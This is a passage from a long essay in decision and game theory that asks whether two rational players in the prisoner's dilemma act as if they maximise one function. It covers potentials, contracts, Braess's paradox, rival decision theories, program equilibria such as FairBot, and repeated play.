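Harsanyi never really answered this. He thought that refusing to call these utilities a measure of welfare, while using them to choose policies, merely disguised one's utilitarianism. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi and Sen may have disagreed about what makes a quantity meaningful. Harsanyi perhaps wanted a way to measure it, while Sen was content to rely on introspection. Greaves herself thinks that before decision theory, "well-being" did not pick out any one numerical scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to propose one. She calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". John Weymark, who formalised Sen's objection, conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that Broome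 and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. He did not think that it settled the matter in Harsanyi's favour.

Sen seems to be right about what the theorem proves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that getting from Harsanyi's sums to utilitarianism requires the extra premise that utility rises in a straight line with well-being. Greaves may still be right that this premise is partly a decision about what to mean by "well-being".

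The result about DD holds either way. Sen points out that well-being might be a curved function of utility, but as long as it rises with utility, a player who has more utility in CC than in DD also has more well-being there. Any total that puts positive weight on both players' well-being is therefore higher in CC. Objections to applying the Pareto condition to gambles don't change this, because CC and DD are both certain outcomes.

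To defend DD as the pair's best outcome, one would have to say that at least one player is worse off with the outcome they prefer. People do sometimes want what is bad for them, so Harsanyi suggested using the preferences they would have with perfect information and careful reasoning. The payoff table should then record those preferences. If the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer CC to DD, and the proof applies as before.

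## What the defecting pair can be said to maximise

No positive weighting of the players' interests ranks mutual defection (DD) highest, but a function that game theorists call a potential does. We can calculate it from what each player gains by defecting, so it is less contrived than a function that assigns 1 to whatever the pair happened to do. Whether the pair really maximises it depends on which menus, or sets of outcomes, the pair can choose from.

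### The dilemma's potential

A potential is a function on outcomes that changes by exactly the mover's gain whenever a single player switches act. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory in 1996, and a game that has a potential is a potential game. Formally, *P* is a potential if, for every player *i* and any two of that player's acts *s* and *t*,

*P*(*t*, others) − *P*(*s*, others) = *U*ᵢ(*t*, others) − *U*ᵢ(*s*, others)

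whatever the others are doing. The same *P* has to work for every player, and many games have no such function.

To find the dilemma's potential, start by giving CC the number 0. A player who defects alone from CC gains 2, so CD and DC both get 2. The player who defects second gains 1, so DD gets 3. The four possible switches all check out. (This calculation is the author's own, as are the others below that use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.)

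| Switch | Who moves | Mover's payoff | Mover's gain | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC to DC | Player 1 | 3 to 5 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| CC to CD | Player 2 | 3 to 5 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| CD to DD | Player 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| DC to DD | Player 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 |

In his lecture slides *Potential Games*, Apt uses slightly different payoffs, so that a player who switches to defecting gains exactly 1. The potential is then the number of players who defect, and this also holds in his version for any number of players.

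Suppose the players start at CC and take turns reconsidering their acts. Every switch that benefits the mover raises the potential, and the players stop at DD after two switches. In other potential games, players can stop at an outcome where no single switch raises the potential, even though it is higher at another outcome. This can't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, because DD is the only Nash equilibrium and therefore maximises the potential. So two independent players in a prisoner's dilemma act as if they were jointly maximising one function.

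Economists have asked the same question about markets. A monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive market behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, studied the case in between, where a few firms compete strategically. She derived the conditions under which the firms act as if an agent were maximising what she calls a "fictitious" objective function.

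An exact potential combines gains made by different people, so it depends on the arbitrary units of their utilities. If we multiply player 1's utilities by ten, the route from CC to DD through DC brings gains of 20 and then 1, while the route through CD brings gains of 2 and then 10. No function can rise by both 21 and 12 between the same two outcomes. But the numbers 0, 2, 2 and 3 still go up whenever a mover gains and down whenever a mover loses. A function with this weaker property is called an ordinal potential, and it is enough to say that the pair acts as if maximising one function.

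### Why mutual cooperation comes last

The potential ranks DD first, CD and DC joint second, and CC last. The players' total utility, on the scales in the payoff table, ranks the outcomes in the opposite order. This is because the potential changes only by what the player who switches gains or loses, whatever the effect on the other player. When player 1 defects from CC, player 1 gains 2 and player 2 loses 3, but the potential rises by 2.

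*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) separates these effects by splitting the payoffs of any finite game into three parts. The "nonstrategic" part of a player's payoff depends only on what the other players do. The "potential" part captures how far the players' incentives fit a single function. The "harmonic" part, which the prisoner's dilemma lacks, captures conflicts in which the players' incentives to change strategy form a cycle.

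We find the nonstrategic part of player 1's payoffs by averaging over player 1's own acts. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 or 5, an average of 4. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 or 1, an average of 0.5.

| Player 1's payoff | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part that depends only on player 2's act** | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| **The rest** | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

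If the pair moves from DD to CC, player 1 gains 3.5 in the top row and loses 1.5 in the middle row. The potential reflects only the middle row, so it leaves out the whole benefit of the partner's cooperation.

We can remove the dilemma without changing the game's potential. Suppose a benefactor gives each player 4 extra units of utility whenever the *other* player defects. Two cooperators still get 3 each and a lone defector still gets 5, but a lone cooperator now gets 4 and two defectors get 5 each. The first player to defect still gains 2 by doing so, and the second still gains 1, so the potential is unchanged. But DD is now the best outcome for both players. Candogan and colleagues show that adjusting the nonstrategic part in this way can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes.

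Someone who knew only the potential could therefore predict that the pair will end at DD, but not whether its members would be glad or sorry about it. The potential satisfies the bare-fit reading of "the pair maximises a utility function" but not the Pareto reading.

### Matching pennies

Not every pair has even this much. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a unit from player 2 if the sides match and loses a unit to player 2 if they differ.

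Suppose both show heads. Player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails, going from −1 to 1. Player 1 then gains 2 by switching to tails too. Player 2 gains 2 by going back to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by following. Both players are now showing heads again, after four switches that each benefited the player who made it. A potential would have had to rise by 8 and end up where it started, so the game has no potential. It has no ordinal potential either, since nothing can keep rising around a loop. (In the dilemma, the gains around the corresponding loop are 2, 1, −1 and −2, which add up to zero.)

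Candogan and colleagues give matching pennies as an example of a harmonic game, whose potential part is zero. In its only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, so each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. It is hard to infer from this what the pair might be maximising.

### Removing acts from each player separately

A single choice of DD fits many functions, so the potential deserves credit only if it also fits what the pair does when its options change. One way to change them is to take an act away from one player or from both. This gives nine possible menus. Four of them contain a single outcome and so leave no choice. The pair's choices from the other five are:

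| Player 1's acts | Player 2's acts | Menu | What the pair does | Outcome in the menu with the highest potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or D | C or D | CC, CD, DC, DD | DD | DD |
| C or D | C only | CC, DC | DC | DC |
| C or D | D only | CD, DD | DD | DD |
| C only | C or D | CC, CD | CD | CD |
| D only | C or D | DC, DD | DD | DD |

The potential fits the pair's choices every time. The pair takes CD and DC over CC, and takes DD over either CD or DC. Only two of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes without ties fit these choices. Both put DD first and CC last, and they differ only in whether CD or DC comes second. This is decent evidence for an as-if function, because the choices could easily have ruled out all 24.

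No utility function on the outcomes fits the pair's choices in matching pennies, where player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. If player 2 can show only heads, player 1 shows heads, so the pair chooses HH over TH. If player 1 can show only tails, player 2 shows heads, so the pair chooses TH over TT. If player 2 can show only tails, player 1 shows tails, so the pair chooses TT over HT. If player 1 can show only heads, player 2 shows tails, so the pair chooses HT over HH. These choices form a cycle, so a utility function that fit them would have to rank HH above itself.

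This supports Drexler's stronger claim, that rational agents together may maximise nothing at all, better than a single play of the prisoner's dilemma does. It also shows that failing to maximise anything is different from failing to serve the members. In matching pennies, one player wins whatever the other loses, so no outcome is Pareto-dominated. The defecting pair has been consistent so far, but it ends up with an outcome that neither member wants.

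### What Sprumont proved

According to *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), Amartya Sen showed that a preference relation can account for a single chooser's choices across menus exactly when those choices satisfy two conditions, α and γ. Condition α, or contraction consistency, requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. Condition γ requires that an option chosen from each of several menus also be chosen from the menu that combines them.

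The economist Yves Sprumont looked for similar conditions for groups. In Sprumont (2000), *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, an observer doesn't know the players' preferences but sees which joint acts they select as each player's available acts vary. These choices are "Nash-rationalizable" if we can give each player a ranking of the outcomes that makes the selected joint acts exactly the game's Nash equilibria, whatever acts are available. Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, states Sprumont's result for two players. Their choices are Nash-rationalizable if and only if they meet two conditions:

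- Persistence under contraction: if the players select a joint act from a menu, they also select it from any smaller menu that still contains it. When only one player has a choice and something selected from the larger menu is still available, they must also select nothing from the smaller menu that they passed over in the larger one.
- Persistence under expansion: if the players select a joint act from each of two menus, they also select it when each player has all the acts that either menu gave them.

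The defecting pair meets both because its choices are Nash equilibria. Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, proves a related result for players whose preferences are known. Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that satisfies his four axioms, one of which is a version of α in which players lose acts separately.

Sprumont's abstract also reports a result that seems at first to undermine the argument from the prisoner's dilemma. If two players always select a single joint act and their choices are Nash-rationalizable, those choices are also "Pareto-rationalizable", which means that some pair of rankings would make every selected act the only Pareto-optimal one available. We can find such rankings for the defecting pair by pretending that each player's utility function is the potential. The two players then have the same preferences and pick their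 shared favourite from each menu in the table.

So an observer who sees only these choices cannot tell two people in a prisoner's dilemma from two people whose interests align perfectly. Varying each player's acts separately will therefore never reveal the conflict between what the pair does and what its members want. This doesn't undermine the argument, which takes the players' preferences as given.

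The theorem is also limited in practice because, as Lee notes, it requires observations of every menu. The number of menus rises from nine for two players with two acts each to 1,046,529 for two players with ten acts each.

### A contract for the outcome both prefer

None of the nine menus contains just CC and DD. If both players can play either act, CD and DC are also possible, and taking an act away from either player removes CC or DD. Someone choosing directly among outcomes could face any of 15 menus, but six of these, including the one with only CC and DD, can't arise from limiting each player's acts separately. Those six menus require someone to make one player's options depend on what the other does, and Sprumont's theorem doesn't cover them.

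A contract can link the two players' choices. Suppose it binds both players to cooperate if both sign it, and both defect if either refuses. Each player then decides only whether to sign.

| | Player 2 signs | Player 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 signs** | CC: 3, 3 | DD: 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 refuses** | DD: 1, 1 | DD: 1, 1 |

Signing is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will sign with probability *q*, signing has an expected utility of 1 + 2*q* and refusing has 1, so signing is better whenever *q* is above zero. Both players therefore sign, and the pair takes CC.

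The case for signing is slightly weaker than the case for defecting in the original game, where defection strictly dominates. Here, if both players refuse, neither gains by signing alone, so double refusal is also a Nash equilibrium and the pair might still end at DD. Having the players decide in turn removes this possibility. If player 1 has signed, player 2 gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, so player 2 signs. Player 1 can foresee this and so signs.

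The pair has now chosen DD from the menu of all four outcomes and CC from the menu of CC and DD. This violates contraction consistency, because DD was still available in the smaller menu and the pair hadn't chosen either of the removed outcomes, CD and DC. We don't expect a diner who orders fish from a menu of fish, steak, pasta and soup to switch to steak on hearing that the pasta and soup have run out.

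No ranking without ties fits both choices, because the first requires DD to be above CC and the second requires CC to be above DD. If ties are allowed, a function that gives CC and DD the same number fits these two choices. But it must also fit the choices in the earlier table, where the pair took DD over DC and CD, and took each of those over CC. To fit all of these choices, the function must give all four outcomes the same number, and it would then fit any behaviour.

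The signing game has its own potential, which is 2 if both players sign and 0 otherwise. This potential is highest at CC, whereas the original game's potential is highest at DD. The players have the same preferences over the four outcomes in both games, so a potential depends on how acts lead to outcomes as well as on what the players want.

The prisoner's dilemma can therefore support Drexler's stronger claim, provided that we look at choices from more than one menu. If the players can sign a contract in some plays but not in others, no utility function on the four outcomes accounts for all their choices, except one that ranks the four equally. A single play is not enough to show this, and neither is any number of plays in which the menus differ only because the players have separately lost some of their acts.

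### Gaining by losing options

Another way to test whether the pair is a single maximiser is to take options away and see whether it benefits. A single maximiser can't do better by its own standards after losing options, because whatever is best in the smaller menu was already available in the larger one. The players of the dilemma can:

| Who loses the option to defect | Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Potential |
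|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | DD | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 1 | CD | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Player 2 | DC | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | CC | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If both players lose the option to defect, each gets 3 instead of 1. Neither would give it up alone.

In the last column, the potential falls from 3 to 0 when both players lose the option to defect, so if we score the pair by its potential, it does worse with fewer options, as a maximiser should. It gains only if we score it by its members' payoffs. The commitment test therefore shows that the pair doesn't maximise any Pareto-respecting function, but leaves open whether it maximises something else. Still, both players would vote to ban defection, whereas an agent whose goal really was to maximise the potential would vote against the ban.

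Apt gives an example with more people, in which 4,000 drivers want to get from A to B. They can go through U or through R, and each route has one stretch that always takes 45 minutes and another that takes a hundredth of a minute for every driver on it. At equilibrium the drivers split evenly and the trip takes 65 minutes. Now suppose a road opens from U to R that takes no time to drive. A driver can use it to combine the two crowded stretches, which take at most 40 minutes each, and avoid the 45-minute ones. Every driver does this, so the trip now takes 80 minutes, a result known as Braess's paradox. A single planner who directed all 4,000 cars could ignore the new road and keep the trip at 65 minutes.

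The drivers also act as if they were optimising one function. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every game of this kind has such a function, called a potential. Here the drivers act as if they were minimising it, since they want short travel times. To calculate it, we add up the delay on each stretch of road for one driver, for two drivers, and so on up to the number using it, and then total the stretches. By the author's calculation, opening the new road lowers the potential from 220,020 to 160,040, an improvement by that measure, even though the drivers' combined travel time rises from 260,000 minutes to 320,000.

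Apt also lists possible real-world cases, taken from Wikipedia. For example, traffic sped up in Seoul after the city removed a motorway, and congestion eased in New York in 1990 when 42nd Street closed. These cases are suggestive at best, since traffic can change for other reasons, but the argument depends only on the theoretical result.

Individuals often gain by losing options too. A driver in a game of chicken may win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see, but this works only because the other driver responds to the loss. The pair in the dilemma can gain without anyone outside it reacting, because the gain comes from how the two players respond to each other.

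A dieter who throws away the biscuits is a harder case, because there is no one else to influence. But this dieter doesn't look much like a single maximiser either. Economists often model such a person as two agents, one who plans and one who acts later; *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) does this. If the planner doesn't trust the later self, throwing away the biscuits makes sense for the same reason the two players would welcome a ban on defection.

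### Has the contract created a different pair?

A critic could say that the two choices do not contradict each other, because two different aggregates made them, each with its own composition rule. On this view, the members of the defecting pair chose independently, while the cooperating pair was bound by a contract, so comparing them is like calling one person inconsistent because a neighbour chose differently.

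The critic is right that the contract changes the game, because it changes how the players' acts lead to outcomes. But the players still make separate decisions in their own interests, this time about whether to sign. For a person, we don't normally treat a change like this as creating a new agent. If someone takes tea over coffee from a waiter but coffee over tea from a vending machine, we still think of them as one person and wonder what is wrong with one of the drinks.

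The critic could insist that groups are different because a group's identity depends partly on how its members' acts combine. This is a reasonable way to talk, and it removes the inconsistency, since each arrangement can then have its own as-if function, with DD highest in one and CC highest in the other. But these functions belong to the arrangements. People who say that "the couple" or "the country" has a utility function usually mean that it would keep the same goals if its rules or opportunities changed, which the critic can no longer claim.

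The members' preferences do stay the same, and together with a theory of how the members interact, they explain both choices. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) distinguish between explaining choices by a single preference relation and by a profile of preferences, one for each member. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017), in *General revealed preference theory*, likewise treat group preference and Nash equilibrium as two separate theories of group behaviour. For our pair, a theory of the second kind works with both menus. If the players only ever choose independently, the potential predicts their behaviour just as well and is a good shorthand, but we would have to discard it if someone offered them a contract.

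### Could the outcomes include the procedure?

The inconsistency also disappears if we describe the outcomes in more detail. We can distinguish mutual cooperation that the players choose freely ("free CC") from mutual cooperation that they agree to by contract ("contract CC"). The pair took DD when free CC was available, and contract CC when DD was available. A function that ranks contract CC first, DD second and free CC third fits both choices.

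If we allow every redescription of this kind, any agent counts as a maximiser, but some redescriptions are legitimate. Suppose a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. This violates contraction consistency if the outcomes are just slices. But the guest cares about not being greedy, so taking the medium slice when there is a larger one is, for the guest, a different outcome from taking it when it is the largest.

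The players of the dilemma don't care about the procedure in this way, since each gets 3 from mutual cooperation whether or not they signed a contract. If they disliked contracts, the payoffs would have to include that dislike. A player who would give up more than 2 units to avoid a contract would refuse to sign, so the pair would take DD from both menus and its choices would be consistent.

So the new function puts DD between two outcomes that both players consider equally good. Even Harsanyi's weakest condition, that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are, rules this out. The function also ranks DD above free CC, although both players prefer free CC. We can make the pair consistent by treating the procedure as part of each outcome, but only with a function that depends on the procedure even though neither player's preferences do.

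## Whether rational players would defect

The argument about the pair assumes that rational players in a prisoner's dilemma defect. Most game theorists would agree, but some philosophers and computer scientists think that rational players who reason alike would cooperate. Rational players may also cooperate if they can inspect each other's plans or expect to meet again, although they are then playing a different game.

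### The causal case for defecting

Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, but dominance is not always a good guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He has forgotten that studying makes him more likely to pass. The players in the dilemma aren't making this mistake, because neither player's act affects what the other does.

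Causal decision theorists think a rational player would defect, because they judge an act by what it would bring about. Suppose player 2's choice is already written down in a sealed envelope. A friend who had peeked inside would advise player 1 to defect whether player 2 had chosen to cooperate or defect, so player 1 hardly needs to know what the friend saw.

The argument is just as strong when the players are psychological twins who know that they think the same way. The encyclopedia calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious" because player 1's cooperation would be excellent evidence that player 2 has cooperated too, but wouldn't make player 2 cooperate.

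The philosopher David Lewis took this position in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). In Newcomb's problem, you can take a thousand dollars in front of you, and you get a million if a predictor foresaw that you would leave it. Lewis replaced the predictor with a second prisoner. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other leaves theirs. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner serves as a rough model of the other. Lewis would take the thousand in both problems, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be".

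### Players who expect to choose alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was unhappy with this reasoning. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he describes asking twenty friends to choose C or D by telephone. Each choice would be played against those of all nineteen other players, for $5, $3, $1 or $0 a pairing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told them to get as much money for themselves as possible and to consult nobody. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Even the cooperators disappointed him, since one had tossed a coin and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

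Hofstadter had hoped they would reason as follows. If the problem has a rational answer, all rational players will reach it, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly will both get 39. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Each player would rather everyone cooperated than everyone defected, so each should cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and expect the others to do the same. Two superrational players gain nothing by randomising, because if both cooperate with probability *x*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which is highest when *x* is 1.

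The problem with the analogy is that schoolchildren can't make 49 the right answer by preferring a world in which everyone writes 49. If the causal theorists are right, rationality requires every player to defect, and the players can regret this but not change it. Hofstadter is entitled to say that rational players in the same position will choose alike, but he also needs the claim that a player may decide by comparing everyone cooperating with everyone defecting. Lewis would deny that claim.

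Evidential decision theorists accept that claim. They judge an act by what the agent should expect on learning that they had done it. The earlier calculation in favour of defecting gave player 2 the same probability of cooperating whatever player 1 did. Suppose instead that player 2's choice matches player 1's with probability *p*. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 3*p*, and defecting has 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, which means *p* > 5/7 (about 0.714).

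| Probability that the choices match | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.667 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 0.714 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

This threshold is quite high. Suppose player 1 has no idea what share of people cooperate, thinks every share equally likely, and treats their own choice as a sample of one. The probability that a stranger chooses the same way is then two thirds, which isn't enough. So an evidential decision theorist who only thinks that people are somewhat alike should still defect. In Lewis's version, the threshold is only about 0.5005, because the thousand dollars for defecting is tiny compared with the million that depends on the other prisoner.

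The usual objection to evidential decision theory is that it confuses good news with good results. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential decision theorist would apparently give up smoking to avoid the bad news, even though this can't prevent the cancer. (Some versions of the theory avoid this result.)

### Functional decision theory

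In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) tried to justify cooperation between twins without also recommending that people give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. On their theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

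Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, so will the other, because they are doing the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two results "subjunctively depend" on the same function. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma also share a function. If it outputs C, both cooperate and get 3, and if it outputs D, both defect and get 1. The lesion, by contrast, doesn't compute the decision whether to smoke, so a functional decision theorist treats it as fixed and smokes.

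A causal decision theorist can reply that the cooperating twins do well only because each has a cooperative partner, and that either would have got 5 by defecting. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that this was possible, since the same calculation can't have two different answers. They also reject the complaint that such problems reward irrationality, because the payoffs depend on what agents do or are predicted to do, however they reason.

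This is persuasive for exact copies, but it is much less clear what to say about two people who merely think along similar lines. We would need to know how much of player 2's reasoning would have been different if player 1's had led to C instead of D. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two players whose decisions are 80 percent correlated, and has the agent assume that if it cooperates, the other will too with probability 0.8. With our payoffs, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for defecting. But an evidential decision theorist would do the same calculation, and we still need to know which correlations count as the right kind of dependence.

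This bears on Drexler's claim that systems of rational agents need not maximise a utility function. In an online discussion of his report, a reader who didn't think causal decision theorists should count as rational asked whether the part about Pareto optimality still holds if the agents follow functional decision theory. The reply was that even two such agents might not cooperate in a single play, because their cooperation depends on their beliefs about each other.

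That answer seems right. Suppose two functional decision theorists meet, and each thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the other reasons the same way and that the other will certainly defect if not. Cooperating is then worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Defecting is worth 1, because the other player will defect too, whether or not they reason the same way. Both therefore defect, although they would have cooperated if they had known that they reasoned the same way. If functional decision theory is correct, rational players don't always defect, but some do, and Drexler's argument needs only one such pair.

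### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational agents would learn to limit their own maximising. His "constrained maximiser" does her part in a fair joint plan if she expects to get more from it than if everyone maximised separately. She defects against players she expects to defect. If the other player moves first and cooperates, she cooperates too, even though defecting would get her 5 instead of 3. An evidential decision theorist would defect in that case, because once she knows what the other player did, her own choice gives her no further evidence about it.

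Whether this disposition benefits a player depends on how well people can recognise it. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and half are ordinary maximisers. Constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 percent of the time and otherwise both defect. Ordinary maximisers fool them 20 percent of the time. A constrained maximiser averages 2.6 against other constrained maximisers and 0.8 against ordinary ones, so 1.7 overall. An ordinary maximiser averages 1.8 against constrained maximisers and 1 against other ordinary ones, so 1.4 overall. If ordinary maximisers fool constrained ones 40 percent of the time, the ordinary maximisers do better, averaging 1.8 overall to the constrained maximisers' 1.6.

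The standard reply is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even when it isn't rational to act on it. It might be wise to cultivate a fearsome temper that keeps robbers away, but it doesn't follow that any particular fight is a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position on Newcomb's problem: a rational person would cultivate the disposition to leave the thousand dollars, although actually leaving it is irrational. Gauthier, by contrast, thought that a choice is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

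The reply seems right if we judge acts one at a time, but accepting it still means granting that causal maximisers would often have reason to become constrained maximisers, if they could and if others could see that they had. They would then reach CC together, but by acts that don't maximise their own utility when they perform them. Gauthier's players are therefore less a counterexample to the claim that utility maximisers defect than a reason for maximisers to become a different kind of agent.

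### Programs that read each other

A player can avoid the temptation to defect at the last moment by leaving the decision to a program. If the other player's program can read this one, the other player doesn't have to guess the first player's disposition. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a combination of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different program. The players still maximise in the ordinary causal sense, but they choose programs instead of acts. So, as with a contract, cooperation between programs doesn't show that rational players would cooperate in the original game.

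The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies therefore cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player wants to switch. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the other defect.

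Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a less brittle program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. In fact they cooperate, for the following reason:

1. Let *A* be the statement that bot 1 cooperates and *B* the statement that bot 2 does.
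2. If *A* is provable, then *B* is true, because bot 2 will find the proof and cooperate. Likewise, if *B* is provable, then *A* is true.
3. Anyone who can prove "*A* and *B*" can prove each part. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true.
4. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb covers exactly this situation. If a suitable formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S*", it can prove *S*. The bots' system can prove step 3, so it can prove "*A* and *B*".
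5. Each bot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The two programs don't need the same code, or even quite the same formal system. As long as FairBot's formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

A real program can't search for proofs forever, so later work limits the length of the proofs. A version of FairBot called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares it with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting.

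Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, at least for their proof system. Swapping C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image, such as DupocBot and CupodBot, always make opposite moves against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. They checked this and their other results with the proof assistant Lean.

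Proofs may be hard to find if the other program is, say, a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore study programs that simulate each other instead. One of these, due to Oesterheld (2019), cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs play, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and then each program copies the cooperation of the one it simulated. If the small probability is 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. It would get 3 by cooperating.

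The players also need to know that they are looking at the right program. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who see only part of each other's code. If each player could always swap in a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, program equilibria without randomising can only produce the original game's Nash equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means DD, because neither player can reward cooperation that they can't tell from defection.

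### Playing again and again

Players who expect to meet again can punish each other without reading any code. Suppose both play a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. Each player values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff now. This discount factor, between 0 and 1, can represent impatience or the chance that the game continues.

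A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5. The threat is credible because a player whose opponent will always defect can do no better than to defect too. A harsher punishment would not help players who are less patient to cooperate, since a player can get at least 1 in every round by always defecting.

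An uncertain ending matters because players who know which round is the last have nothing to lose by defecting in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore can't gain them anything later, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first.

When the game is repeated, players cooperate because defecting now would lose them more in later rounds than it gains. The payoff table for one round doesn't include those later losses, so repetition doesn't make cooperation the rational choice in a single play.

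### Why CC is not guaranteed

Programs and repetition make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. If player 2's program always defects, player 1 can get at most 1, and gets it by also using a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium however much information the programs have about each other. In repeated play, it is also an equilibrium for both players to defect in every round, whatever the discount factor, because if player 2 always defects, player 1 can only lose by cooperating.

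Rational players would not necessarily submit FairBot to avoid DD. Submitting it is weakly dominant if the only alternative is a program that always defects, just as signing was in the contract game. But it is no longer weakly dominant if player 2 might submit a program that always cooperates, because against that program the defector gets 5 and FairBot only 3. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which exploits unconditional cooperators and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. However, they ran into several obstacles when they tried to say what would make a program of this kind optimal.

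Many other equilibria exist besides CC and DD. Tennenholtz proved that programs can achieve in equilibrium any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, possibly at random, provided that each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves, which is 1 in the dilemma. In one such equilibrium, player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates half the time, giving player 1 an average of 4 and player 2 an average of 1.5. Player 2 accepts this because player 1's program would defect if player 2 resisted.

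Repeated play has similar equilibria. Player 1 can defect in every other round while player 2 always cooperates, if the discount factor is at least about 0.85 and any departure from the pattern triggers permanent defection. The players could also take turns exploiting each other, which gives each a long-run average payoff of 2.5. Taking turns requires a discount factor of only 0.25, so players too impatient to sustain mutual cooperation can still do better than DD.

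Rational players may therefore disagree about which equilibrium to aim for, and end up in one that both dislike. The forum post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* raises a similar problem about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. It argues that people choose among the many possible divisions by relying on fairness, which a utility function over the money leaves out. Even if fairness is added to the utility function, the new game may have several equilibria. In our payoff table, symmetry makes CC an obvious choice, and theories of team reasoning try to explain why players would settle on it. Few real disputes are so symmetrical, however.

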